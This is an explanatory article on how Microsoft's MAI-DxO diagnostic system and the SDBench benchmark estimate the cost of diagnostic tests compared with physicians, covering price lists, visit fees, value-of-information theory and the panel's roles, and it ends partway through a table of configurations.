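# What diagnostic tests cost when ordered by Microsoft's MAI-DxO and by physicians

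## The study and what it measured

MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, is a set of instructions and steps that makes one language model act as a panel of doctors working through a patient's case. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published "Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" in *Science*. They compared MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on how often each reached the right diagnosis and how much their tests would have cost.

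MAI-DxO was far more accurate than the physicians, but whether it was also cheaper depended on how the researchers configured it. With no budget, its average estimated bill was $5,431 a case, compared with $4,725 for the physicians. With a budget, the bill fell to $2,241 in one configuration and $1,303 in another, and accuracy fell by only two to four percentage points. These figures come from Antipov (2026), *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, a Russian-language account of the paper. The account rightly concludes that the results do not support a blanket claim that AI picks the cheaper route to a diagnosis. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says work-ups cost less when MAI-DxO designs them but does not mention a budget.

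### One case from start to finish

Doctors usually work by sequential diagnosis. They hear a complaint, ask about it, examine the patient, order tests, and revise their guess until they are sure enough to stop. Most evaluations of medical AI instead give the model a written summary that already includes the findings and ask for the diagnosis, often from a list of options. These evaluations can't measure the cost of the tests a model would order, because the model already has the results.

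The researchers therefore built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), a simulation that turns a published case into an exercise for one player, either a physician or an AI system. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) first described the benchmark and its rules. The player starts with a summary of two or three sentences. On each turn, the player may ask questions about the patient's history or physical examination, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

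The preprint includes the transcript of a run from June 26, 2025, on a case that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the same day. A 63-year-old woman had breathlessness and swelling, and scans had shown thickened soft tissue around her heart and blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen. MAI-DxO's first three turns each consisted of five questions. The answers revealed two months of unusual thirst, a recent diagnosis of central diabetes insipidus (a hormonal disorder of water balance), and more detail on the scans, including thickening around both kidneys. All fifteen questions counted as one doctor's visit with a fixed fee, so they added little to the bill.

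It then ordered its first tests, three inexpensive sets of blood tests. The main one measured IgG4, an antibody that is often high in the condition then at the top of its list. The IgG4 level was normal, so that condition dropped to third place and Erdheim-Chester disease moved to first. Erdheim-Chester is a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the body's tissues. It next placed a larger order for a needle biopsy of the tissue around the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones, and a genetic test on the biopsy sample. The biopsy showed the cells and staining pattern that the panel had named beforehand as proof of the disease, and the X-rays showed matching bone changes.

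Once a player commits to a diagnosis, one part of SDBench adds up the estimated cost of everything the player ordered, and another grades the diagnosis.

### The Gatekeeper

A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file, which the player never sees, and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. In the preprint, the Gatekeeper was OpenAI's o4-mini, following rules that physicians had written. It may give out only what a real doctor could have learned from the same question or test, and it does not interpret results or offer hints. It withholds scans until the player orders them, and it reveals a finding that would settle the diagnosis by itself only when the player orders the exact test that would produce it. It also refuses vague requests such as "blood work". The player has to order a specific test, such as a complete blood count, which can then be priced.

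A published case contains only the tests that the patient's real doctors ran, and players in the pilot studies kept asking for others. At first the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available", which revealed that the real doctors had not run the test and discouraged players from pursuing reasonable alternatives. The researchers then had the Gatekeeper make up a realistic result that fits the rest of the case. Players cannot tell these synthetic results from real ones.

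Synthetic results can be central to a case. In the transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case, labels added for the reader mark each answer as real or synthetic. The routine blood counts and inflammation markers were real, but the results that were turning points in the case (the IgG4 level, the biopsy and the leg X-rays) were written by a language model that had the published diagnosis in its file.

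It is hard to say how much the use of synthetic results matters. They should resemble what the real tests would have found, and physicians and AI systems get them from the same source. But in real testing, a biopsy needle can miss the diseased tissue, and a blood marker can be normal in someone who has the disease. If synthetic results are cleaner than real ones, a physician or AI system that picks the right test early gets a clear answer early and stops spending, so the simulated bill is lower than a hospital's would be. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, both real and synthetic. The reviewers flagged eight as possible problems but decided after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis. The review is better evidence that the responses didn't leak the diagnosis than that the synthetic results were as messy as real ones, because the problems the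 preprint lists for reviewers to look for were mostly kinds of leak.

### The Judge

A second language model, the Judge, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one and scores it on a physician-written scale from 1 to 5, with access to the full case file. Matching the words would not work, because two doctors can describe the same illness differently and treat it identically. In the preprint, the Judge ran on OpenAI's o3.

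A 5 means the answer is clinically identical to the published diagnosis, or more specific in a relevant way. A 4 means the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly off, and treatment would stay largely the same. A 3 means the answer is in the right general category but contains a major error, for instance about the cause or site, that would change the work-up or prognosis. A 2 means the answer shares only superficial features with the right one, and a 1 means there is no meaningful overlap. In this study, "accuracy" means the share of cases that score 4 or 5.

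The pass mark can affect cost because a physician or AI system can pass without ordering a final test to establish a secondary detail.

The Judge and the best MAI-DxO results in the preprint both used o3, and a model might grade answers more leniently when they are phrased the way it would phrase them. The researchers found little sign of this when they compared the Judge's pass-or-fail verdicts with those of in-house physicians on 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 from human participants. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), was 0.70 for the MAI-DxO answers and 0.87 for the human ones. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the Judge had been too strict.

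### The two sets of cases

The version of SDBench published in *Science* has two parts. The first is a set of 304 clinicopathological conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, teaching cases in which doctors work through a puzzling patient's illness to a confirmed diagnosis. The researchers took consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025. Some ended in a common illness such as Covid-19 pneumonia, and others in a very obscure one, such as low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormonally active tumor. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients turns out to be healthy.

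These cases are also published, so some may have been in a language model's training data. That would distort both the accuracy and the cost figures, because a model that has partly memorized a case can name the disease after very few tests. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, until they had settled their methods. Most of the 56 were published after the tested models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases. This safeguard is weaker for newer models, whose training data may include more of the 56 cases.

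The second part is a set of 325 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of emergency department records. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes these as the more typical cases, and they partly answer the complaint that testing on rare cases reveals little about everyday practice. Antipov reports accuracy of 80.3 percent for MAI-DxO and 46.8 percent for physicians, a smaller gap than in the first part but still a wide one.

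### From preprint to *Science*

The study exists in two main versions under the same title, and their dollar figures should not be mixed. The preprint appeared in June 2025 alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, which presented MAI-DxO as a way to turn any language model into a virtual panel of clinicians. The preprint ran MAI-DxO mainly on o3 and compared it with 21 physicians from the US and the UK, who worked without search engines or reference material. The widely repeated claim that MAI-DxO costs 20 percent less than doctors comes from this version, and even there it held only for a configuration with a budget. Without a budget, MAI-DxO cost more than the physicians.

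According to a copy of the preprint dated September 1, 2025, the authors were submitting the work for peer review. *Science* published the reviewed paper on October 22, 2026, with three substantial additions.

Besides the emergency cases, the study added a group of open-book physicians, who could use textbooks and the internet. In the preprint, physicians could use neither, because the journal cases are online and a search might turn up the answer. But doctors routinely look things up in practice, so the ban made the comparison easy to dismiss. Open-book physicians solved 36 percent of the hard cases, compared with 22 percent for closed-book physicians and 83 percent for MAI-DxO.

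The third was a newer base model, the language model MAI-DxO runs on. The main results now use OpenAI's GPT-5, and the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, according to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The base model accounts for most of the accuracy. With a short, plain prompt and no panel, GPT-5 solved 78.9 percent of the hard cases, about four percentage points lower than with MAI-DxO.

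All 15 authors work for Microsoft and own shares in it, as Antipov points out, and nobody outside the company has yet replicated the results. The same team designed MAI-DxO, the simulation used to test it, the grading and the method of pricing tests. Peer review helps, but reviewers do not normally rerun experiments. Outside researchers may be able to rerun this one, because 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that Microsoft will release SDBench's evaluation code and its cost-estimation algorithm to researchers. They would need the algorithm to check the claims about cost.

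### Why the researchers measured cost

The study's main measure was accuracy, and its secondary measure was cost. It included cost partly to discourage excessive testing. If tests were free, the best strategy in SDBench would be to order every scan and biopsy that might help, which no hospital would allow. The preprint found that among language models running without MAI-DxO, the more accurate ones tended to have higher costs, and the most accurate was also the most expensive. Harsha Nori, one of the lead authors, told Reuters that the team wanted to measure "how judiciously and carefully" a system goes through a work-up, as The Express Tribune reports.

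The second reason was that cost can stand in for burdens that are harder to measure. Expensive tests are often also invasive, slow to return results, or subject to an insurer's approval. Cost is only a rough proxy, because an MRI scan is expensive but mostly harmless, while a spinal tap costs less but involves a needle in the back. Nori and colleagues accept that a system for real patients would have to weigh risk, discomfort and waiting time separately. They call their cost figures first-order approximations, useful mainly for comparing players who all face the same prices.

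The cost is a simulated bill for the patient's care, made up of list prices for the tests plus fixed visit fees. Сизов mistakenly describes it as the cost of running the AI, which was about 15 cents a case in the preprint, while the simulated bills ran to thousands of dollars. No hospital spent or saved this money, as EconoTimes notes, because no one carried out the ordered tests.

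## How each test was given a price

Players in SDBench type their orders in their own words, but hospitals price tests by billing code. An automated cost estimator therefore translates each order into one or more CPT codes, the standard US codes for medical tests and procedures. It then looks up a price for each code and adds it to the running total for the case.

### From an order to a price

One of MAI-DxO's first orders for the 63-year-old woman was "Serum IgG4 concentration". To price an order like this, a language model first picks a billing code for it. In ordinary US billing, the code would be 82787, which covers the subclasses of the antibody IgG. The estimator then looks up the code in a price table. For the preprint, Nori and colleagues used a 2023 table that a large US health system had published under a federal price transparency rule.

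Some orders need several codes, so the estimator can assign more than one. Later in the same case, a single order included a needle biopsy guided by a CT scan, an examination of the tissue, and stains for five different proteins. A US hospital would normally bill separately for the needle procedure, the CT guidance, the examination and each stain. The number of tests a player orders can therefore differ from the number of charges. MAI-DxO had instructions to order at most three tests per turn, but it counted "ESR and CRP", two blood markers of inflammation with a code each, as one test.

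The estimator matched more than 98 percent of requested tests to a code, and a language model estimated the price of the rest. Physicians in the preprint ordered an average of 7.2 tests per case, so at that rate the model would have estimated at most about one price every seven cases. These prices may still account for more than 2 percent of the total cost, because unusual genetic tests are harder to match and more likely to be expensive.

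The match rate also doesn't measure how often the model picked the right code. Some wrong codes would not change the price. For example, *Internal Price List 2026* (2026), from the Maine health care provider Martin's Point, has one code for a test that detects three respiratory viruses and another for a test that detects the same three plus RSV. Both tests cost $293.40.

Biopsies leave more room for error. Code 27040 covers a biopsy of superficial soft tissue at the pelvis or hip and costs $492.94 in Columbia Basin Hospital's *Chargemaster for CMS Pricing Transparency* (2022). If the model had treated the order in the woman's case as a plain "soft-tissue biopsy" and chosen that code, the order would have counted as a match, but the bill would have left out the CT guidance, the stains, and the extra difficulty of reaching tissue beside a kidney.

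The wording of an order could therefore affect the bill, even though the same price table applies to everyone. MAI-DxO named every stain in its biopsy order. A physician in a hurry might type "perirenal biopsy", get much the same result from the Gatekeeper, and be charged only for the needle procedure. Errors like this would make the physicians' tests look less expensive than they were.

One configuration of MAI-DxO runs several panels on the same case. For this configuration, the estimator adds up the cost of all the tests the panels ordered, counting each duplicated test only once.

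### The visit fee

The estimator charges $300 per visit for questions and physical examinations instead of looking up their prices. A visit covers any number of consecutive questions and ends when the player orders a test. Fifteen questions before the first test cost $300 in total, while five before it and one after it cost $600. In the preprint, a configuration of MAI-DxO that could ask questions but not order tests was charged $300 a case, however many questions it asked.

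Real visits vary in price. Revere Health's *Procedure Pricing*, from a medical group in Utah, describes five levels of office visit, from a simple one that may not require a physician to a comprehensive evaluation of serious or worsening problems. Most SDBench patients would probably be near the top of that scale, so a single fee distorts costs less here than it would in general practice.

The rule for counting visits is more artificial. SDBench charges $300 for a new visit when a player asks another question after a blood test, while a hospital doctor can usually return to the bedside with one more question without triggering a new charge. The rule gives players a reason to ask all their questions before ordering tests, and it could favor a system that asks many questions at once.

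MAI-DxO's simulated bill also includes the visit fee, although no doctor asks its questions. Including the fee amounts to assuming that a hospital using MAI-DxO would still pay for ordinary visits.

### The price list in *Science*

The *Science* version reportedly takes its prices from Kaiser Permanente Washington's chargemaster as of April 2026. A chargemaster is a hospital's or health system's full list of prices, and Kaiser Permanente is a large US organization that insures and treats patients.

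Kaiser Permanente's *Price transparency in Washington* lists only one hospital in the state, Central Medical Center, and describes it as small, with limited inpatient operations. That makes it an odd source of prices for the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, many of which come from a large teaching hospital with tests that a small one may not offer. If the researchers used only this hospital's file, they would have needed another source, or a language model's estimate, for any test missing from it. The 98 percent match rate in the preprint doesn't show how many of the tests were in this file, because it applied to a different table.

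Hospitals also update these files, so reproducing the bills in *Science* would require the version from April 2026. Trilliant Health's catalog of hospital price files lists a copy downloaded in November 2025 (*Central Medical Center*, 2025).

The change of price list may explain part of the rise in the physicians' average bill, from $2,963 in the preprint to $4,725 in *Science*.

### A sample bill

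The bill below uses real list prices, but the patient is imaginary and doesn't come from the study. The patient has had fever, abdominal pain and weight loss for several weeks, keeps cats, and often walks in woods with ticks. The test prices come from PVHMC's *Charge Master B*, the part of a Californian hospital's chargemaster that covers only items beginning with B, so the choice of tests is slightly odd.

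| Turn | What the player does | Charge | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks five questions (first visit) | $300.00 | $300.00 |
| 2 | Orders a Lyme disease antibody test | $8.69 | $308.69 |
| 2 | Orders a Babesia antibody test (a tick-borne parasite) | $36.00 | $344.69 |
| 2 | Orders a Bartonella antibody test (cat scratch disease) | $33.00 | $377.69 |
| 3 | Asks two more questions (second visit) | $300.00 | $677.69 |
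| 4 | Orders a test for bacterial DNA | $275.96 | $953.65 |
| 4 | Orders a barium enema (an X-ray study of the colon) | $2,251.00 | $3,204.65 |

The barium enema makes up 70 percent of this bill, and the three antibody tests together make up about 2 percent. If the Lyme test were priced ten times too low, correcting it would add less than $80, while a 10 percent error in the price of the barium enema would change the total by $225. The accuracy of a simulated bill therefore depends mostly on a few expensive items. The second visit added more to the bill than all three antibody tests combined. The player could have avoided it by asking all seven questions at the start, which would have brought the total to $2,904.65.

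### What a list price measures

A chargemaster price is what a hospital charges before any discount. Kaiser Permanente says these charges are the same for all patients, whatever their insurance, and that most patients should not expect to pay them.

Insurers negotiate rates with each hospital in advance, so two insurers can pay the same hospital different amounts for the same scan. Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, pays rates that the government sets, usually well below the list price.

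The hospital's own cost is different again. It includes staff time, supplies, and a share of the building and equipment. If a hospital already has an MRI scanner and someone to run it, one more scan may cost it very little, even if the list price is several thousand dollars.

A $1,000 saving on the simulated bill is therefore a saving at list prices. An insurer would usually save less, and a hospital that earns money from each test might lose income. The federal transparency rule also requires hospitals to publish their negotiated rates, so researchers could price the same orders at what insurers pay. That would give a better estimate of the financial effect, though it would still vary by hospital and insurer.

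### Which price errors change the ranking

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that costs vary by region, health system and payer. Using the same prices for physicians and AI helps more with some kinds of pricing error than with others.

Suppose one player orders 25 blood tests and one scan over two visits, and another orders five blood tests and two scans in one visit. Say each blood test costs $40 and each scan costs $2,000, close to PVHMC's prices for an antibody test and a barium enema.

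| Prices | 25 blood tests, one scan, two visits | Five blood tests, two scans, one visit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | $3,600 | $4,500 |
| All tests at half price | $2,100 | $2,400 |
| Only scans at half price | $2,600 | $2,500 |
| Only blood tests at four times the price | $6,600 | $5,100 |

Halving every test price lowers both bills, but the blood-test player's is still smaller. So if list prices are all twice what insurers pay, the comparison between players largely holds. Larger price cuts can change the ranking, but only because the $300 visit fee stays fixed while test prices fall. In this example, the two bills would be equal, at $1,350, if every test cost a quarter of its starting price.

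An error in relative prices may change which player is cheaper. Halving only the price of scans makes the player who orders scans the cheaper one, and so does quadrupling only the price of blood tests.

Differences of this size occur in real price lists. PVHMC charges $36 for a Babesia antibody test. CGH Medical Center (2022), an Illinois hospital, lists antibody tests for herpes at $185.50 and $197, and one for the fungus Aspergillus at $439. These are different tests, so the comparison is rough, but $160 is within the range that hospitals charge for a blood test.

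Relative prices also vary within a single organization. On the Georgia fee list from Kaiser Permanente (2026), a pelvic ultrasound costs $234 and a stress test $213, so the ultrasound costs 10 percent more. On the Northern California list from Kaiser Permanente (2026), they cost $445 and $282, so the ultrasound costs 58 percent more.

How much pricing errors matter depends on the gap between the bills. If every price is within a factor of *k* of the correct one, the ratio between two bills can be wrong by a factor of at most *k*². It would be that far off only if every test on one bill were overpriced by a factor of *k* and every test on the other were underpriced by the same factor.

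In *Science*, the physicians' average bill was 3.6 times that of the cheapest budgeted configuration of MAI-DxO. At least some prices would have to be wrong by a factor of about 1.9 to reverse that ranking. The factor is about 1.45 for the other budgeted configuration, whose bill was a little under half the physicians'. Individual prices can easily be that far off, but almost all the errors would also have to raise the physicians' bill relative to MAI-DxO's, which is unlikely when both order many of the same common tests.

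Pricing errors could much more easily reverse the comparison between the physicians and MAI-DxO with no budget. MAI-DxO's bill was only 15 percent higher, so errors of about 7 percent could reverse the ranking if they overstated its bill and understated the physicians'. Outside researchers could check both comparisons by pricing the same orders from several hospitals' lists, if Microsoft releases the orders along with its cost algorithm.

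### What the bill leaves out

Using the same prices for everyone does less to keep the comparison fair when the estimator omits a cost, because some players would incur more of it than others. Nori and colleagues name three omitted costs: the time physicians spend reporting on tests, equipment maintenance, and patients' travel. A radiologist must read a scan and a pathologist must examine a biopsy, whereas a machine produces a routine blood count with little help. Leaving out reporting time therefore favors players who order more scans and biopsies.

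The estimates also leave out the cost of waiting for results. The researchers tested this indirectly by running MAI-DxO on the 56 newest cases in two ways, once allowing several questions or tests per turn and once allowing only one request at a time. Accuracy was 83.9 percent both times, but the average bill was $5,084 with several requests per turn and $3,991 with one. In a hospital, each result might take hours or days to arrive while the patient occupies a bed, and one extra night could easily cost more than the $1,093 saved.

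The researchers used the more expensive method for their main results because clinicians had told them it was more realistic. The physicians in the preprint made one request at a time, and waiting added nothing to the bill, so their costs may have appeared lower than they would have been in practice.

The prices also exclude the cost of treating complications. A biopsy can cause bleeding, and some patients react badly to the contrast dye used in scans. Including this cost would add most to the bills of physicians or AI systems that order invasive tests.

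The bill also stops when the player commits to a diagnosis, right or wrong, and it never includes treatment. A real patient with the wrong diagnosis might then have unsuitable treatment, return visits and more tests. Physicians were wrong far more often than MAI-DxO, so leaving out these later costs probably makes physicians look cheaper, and could have a larger effect than any other omission. Measuring this effect would require following patients after the diagnosis, which SDBench can't do.

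The cost of running the AI is also missing, but it was 15 cents a case in the preprint. A newer model might cost more, but even a hundredfold increase would bring it only to $15, or about 1 percent of the bill for the cheapest configuration in *Science*. A hospital would probably spend more connecting the system to its patient records and paying doctors to check its recommendations.

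## How MAI-DxO weighs a test's cost against its information

The simulated bill shows what a player spent only after the case is over. Before ordering each test, the player has to judge whether the result is likely to be worth the price. Decision theory has an exact rule for this, which MAI-DxO follows only loosely.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For a diagnostic test, the calculation compares two situations. In one, the doctor names the likeliest disease now. In the other, the doctor sees the test result and then names whichever disease looks likeliest. If every correct diagnosis is worth the same amount and a wrong one is worth nothing, then:

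*value of information = worth of a correct diagnosis × (chance of being right after the test − chance of being right now)*

The chance of being right after the test is an average over its possible results, because the doctor has to order it before knowing the result. The rule is to order the test if its value exceeds its cost. Cost can include pain, risk and delay as well as money, as long as someone is willing to express them all in the same units.

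Researchers have been applying this kind of reasoning to diagnosis since the 1960s. Gorry and Barnett (1968) described an early attempt in *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis*. Horvitz, Breese and Henrion (1988) covered the general approach in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*. Horvitz is also the last-named author of the MAI-DxO preprint, so unfamiliarity with the theory does not explain why MAI-DxO departs from it.

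Nori and colleagues write that programs built this way reached expert level in a few areas, including kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. The programs did not spread widely, mainly because someone had to get detailed figures from experts on how each finding relates to each disease.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor has narrowed a case down to two diseases, A with a probability of 60 percent and B with a probability of 40 percent. A correct diagnosis is worth $10,000. A $50 blood test is right 80 percent of the time, whichever disease the patient has. A positive result points to A and a negative one to B. A $2,000 biopsy is always right.

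Of 100 such patients, 60 would have disease A and 40 would have disease B. Of those with A, 48 would test positive and 12 negative. Of those with B, eight would test positive and 32 negative. So 48 of the 56 positive results and 32 of the 44 negative results would be correct.

| Plan | Chance of a correct diagnosis | Expected spending | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess disease A | 60% | $0 | $6,000 |
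| Blood test alone | 80% | $50 | $7,950 |
| Biopsy at once | 100% | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Blood test and biopsy together | 100% | $2,050 | $7,950 |
| Blood test, then a biopsy only if it is negative | 92% | $930 | $8,270 |

The best plan is to start with the blood test, because it picks out the patients who can do without a biopsy. That makes it worth more than its own accuracy suggests. A doctor who compared the two tests one at a time would miss this and go straight to the biopsy, which comes out $50 ahead of the blood test.

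The best plan stops testing after a positive result because few positive results are wrong. Biopsies for all 56 patients who tested positive would cost $112,000 and correct eight diagnoses, worth $80,000. Biopsies for the 44 who tested negative cost $88,000 and correct 12 diagnoses, worth $120,000. The best plan leaves eight patients in 100 with the wrong diagnosis because, at these values, correcting those diagnoses would cost more than it is worth.

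That conclusion depends heavily on the $10,000. With the same patients and the same tests, the best plan changes as a correct diagnosis becomes more valuable:

| Worth of a correct diagnosis | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Less than $250 | Guess disease A |
| $250 to $7,333 | Blood test alone |
| $7,333 to $13,375 | Blood test, then a biopsy only if it is negative |
| More than $13,375 | Biopsy at once |

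A biopsy for every patient can be wasteful in one hospital and sensible in another if the two place different values on being right. Anyone who calls a test "low-value" is assuming some figure for what a correct diagnosis is worth, even if they never state it.

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gave doctors a version of the rule that they could use at the bedside. It applies when a doctor can treat a patient for a suspected disease, leave the patient untreated, or run a test first. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above a higher one, and test only if it is in between. The thresholds depend on how accurate and how risky the test is, and on how much good or harm the treatment would do.

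In the example, if a correct diagnosis is valued at $10,000, the biopsy is worth its cost only when the probability of disease A is between 20 and 80 percent. A positive blood test raises that probability to 86 percent, so the doctor skips the biopsy, but a negative one lowers it to 27 percent, so the doctor goes on to order it.

### The five roles

In the preprint, MAI-DxO uses a simulated debate rather than this calculation. One language model plays five doctors, each with a written role, who argue about what to do next.

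Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, ranked by probability, and revises it after each finding. Nori and colleagues describe the revision as Bayesian, so each new probability should follow from the old one and from how well the disease explains the finding. In the worked example, a positive blood test raises the probability from 60 to 86 percent.

A test looks worthless if the disease it detects isn't on the list of possible diagnoses, so the list matters as much as the probabilities. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the *Science* paper, describes an example. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 with a plain prompt focused on nerve damage, ordered a string of tests and attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier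 gastric bypass operation and a diet with little fruit, and suspected scurvy. It was confirmed by a vitamin C blood test, which GPT-5 could also have ordered.

Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diseases. 字母榜 explains that a test has little value if none of its results would help tell apart two diseases that both explain the symptoms. This criterion considers a test's information but not its price.

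Dr. Challenger argues against whichever disease is in the lead. It looks for evidence that doesn't fit and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. This matters for choosing tests as well as for accuracy, because overconfidence distorts how much a test seems to be worth. Suppose the doctor in the example wrongly believed that disease A had a probability of 95 percent. A negative blood test would lower that only to 83 percent, still too high for a biopsy to be worth its price. Since neither result would change what the doctor did, the blood test would seem worthless. An immediate biopsy would seem to be worth only $500, a quarter of its price. Applying the rule correctly to the wrong probability, the doctor would order nothing and expect to be right 19 times in 20, but would be right only 12 times in 20.

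Dr. Stewardship, the panel member responsible for cost, argues for a cheaper test when one would be as informative and can veto expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much. According to Nori and colleagues, it also made the panel consider whether it could get the same information for less, particularly by asking the patient, as happened with a man who had drunk hand sanitizer.

Dr. Checklist silently checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent. These checks affect cost indirectly. The Gatekeeper refuses vague requests, so a badly named test can waste a turn.

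The roles then debate until they agree on an action, which the preprint calls a "Chain of Debate". All five roles share the base model's knowledge and errors, whereas a panel of five human doctors would bring different training and experience. The arrangement can make the model use knowledge it might otherwise have overlooked, as in the scurvy case, but Dr. Challenger can't raise an objection that depends on a fact the model never learned.

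### Asking, testing or stopping

The panel ends each round by asking up to five questions, ordering up to three tests, or committing to a diagnosis.

Questions are usually the easiest choice to justify. Another question during a visit adds nothing to the bill, so under the rule it is worth asking whenever an answer could change the diagnosis or the choice of tests. After a test, however, another question starts a new $300 visit and may cost more than a blood test.

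The cap on tests works against the best plan in the worked example, which is to see the blood result before deciding on the biopsy. If the panel orders both in the same round, the net value falls by $320, from $8,270 to $7,950. Avoiding the wait may be worth that loss for a very sick patient. The researchers' comparison fits this pattern, since MAI-DxO spent more when it could order several things at once.

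The panel may commit to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold, which Nori and colleagues don't specify. In the theory, the right threshold depends on the price of the next useful test. If a correct diagnosis is worth $10,000 and the only test left is a $2,000 biopsy, a doctor should stop at 80 percent certainty. If a perfect test were available for $200, the doctor should keep going until 98 percent. A fixed threshold would therefore lead the panel to overspend in some cases and stop too early in others, unless Dr. Stewardship corrected for this.

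The transcript also includes a final check after MAI-DxO names a disease. MAI-DxO receives a standard prompt to consider whether it is quite sure and whether another question or test could confirm or rule out the diagnosis. Under the prompt's instructions, it should prefer questions and cheaper or less invasive tests, may order expensive ones where necessary, and should avoid repeating a test. Microsoft AI described this stage more briefly in its 2025 announcement, as a cost check followed by a check of the system's reasoning.

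This message probably pushes spending up as well as down. It encourages the panel to choose cheap tests, but it also prompts the panel to consider another test just after deciding that it needs no more.

### Case 18-2025

The 63-year-old woman with thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys is the journal's Case 18-2025. In the preprint's transcript, the short notes that accompany the panel's two test orders show how it weighed cost.

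After 15 questions, the panel ranked three diseases. IgG4-related disease, an immune condition that can produce masses of scar-like tissue, came first, followed by Erdheim-Chester disease and lymphoma. According to the notes, the IgG4 blood test was the decisive one because a very high level would strongly support the leading diagnosis and the test is inexpensive. Dr. Challenger said that signs of disease in the bones would favor Erdheim-Chester, but agreed that the blood test should come first because it was quicker and cheaper. Dr. Stewardship approved the order because it was limited to three tests, all low-cost, with no duplicates.

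The panel ordered the biopsy only after the IgG4 level came back normal. This sequence resembles the best plan in the worked example, in which a cheap, imperfect test comes before an expensive, more reliable one.

But the resemblance may be superficial. The saving in the worked example comes entirely from patients who skip the biopsy after a positive blood test. In this case, Dr. Stewardship approved the biopsy as essential under a "tissue-proof rule", apparently an instruction to confirm certain diseases by examining tissue. If that rule also covers IgG4-related disease, a high IgG4 level would still have led to a biopsy, and the blood test could not have saved the cost of the biopsy. The blood test could still have influenced which stains to order, though the panel kept the IgG4 stain even after the result was normal.

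The other tests in the first order are harder to justify by the information they provide. Dr. Test-Chooser added routine blood counts and chemistry as a "safety-net", along with two inflammation markers. Its job is to choose tests that distinguish between the leading diseases, but the notes include no explanation of how these tests would do that. Most likely, doctors order them for nearly everyone and the model has learned to do the same. They cost little, and a real patient might benefit from them.

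The second order, a biopsy, is a better example of the theory. Before ordering it, the panel wrote down the result that would prove Erdheim-Chester disease and considered what it would do otherwise. If the sample looked like lymphoma, lymphoma would become the leading diagnosis, and X-rays of the leg bones would still help because lymphoma seldom causes the bone changes typical of Erdheim-Chester. A value-of-information calculation also starts by listing the possible results and what the doctor would conclude from each.

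Dr. Test-Chooser described the X-rays as cheap and potentially "highly suggestive", which would have been a reason to order them first if waiting had no downside. The panel ordered them together with the biopsy, so it paid for the X-rays whether or not the biopsy alone was enough for a diagnosis.

MAI-DxO also ordered a test for a BRAF gene mutation on the biopsy sample, partly because the result would guide treatment. SDBench gives no credit for information about treatment, so a system trying only to maximize its score at the lowest cost would have considered only whether the test helped confirm the diagnosis. A doctor treating this woman would want the result anyway. In this case at least, MAI-DxO seems to have followed ordinary medical practice more than the scoring rules.

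The notes list the diseases in order, without probabilities, and describe the tests as "cheap" or "low-cost", without dollar amounts.

### The budget tracker

Dr. Stewardship can object that a test is expensive, but it has only the base model's general knowledge of what tests cost unless the optional budget tracker is on. Before an order goes through, the tracker uses a separate language model call to estimate the price of each test in it and the total spent on the case so far. The panel compares these estimates with a maximum budget and can cancel any of the tests.

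In the worked example, a panel might order the blood test and the biopsy together. The tracker would estimate the cost at $50 for the blood test and $2,000 for the biopsy, and the panel could cancel the biopsy and wait for the blood result. If it then ordered the biopsy only after a negative result, it would reach the best plan without calculating the value of either test.

A budget is still a poor substitute for a value. A $1,000 limit would rule out the biopsy even after a negative blood test, when the biopsy is worth more than it costs. A $2,050 limit would allow both tests for everyone, including biopsies after positive results. In the theory, a doctor spends more on the patients for whom more information would help most. Because the limit is the same for every case, the panel has to use judgment to identify those patients.

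Budgets are practical because most hospital managers could say what they are prepared to spend on tests, while few could put a dollar value on a correct diagnosis. Microsoft AI presents the budget setting as a way to explore the trade-off between cost and value, and warns that an AI system without limits might order every possible test.

### From instant answer to ensemble

Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO in five main configurations, all with the same underlying structure but with different parts switched on.

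| Configuration | What MAI-DxO can do | How cost enters the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Instant answer | Diagnose from the opening summary | There is nothing to buy |
| Question only | Ask questions, then diagnose | The cost is fixed at one visit |
| Budgeted | Ask questions and order tests | Dr. Stewardship, estimated prices and a maximum budget |
| No budget | Ask questions and order tests | Dr. Stewardship alone |
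| Ensemble | Run several no-budget panels, then have another panel choose among their diagnoses | Dr. Stewardship within each panel |

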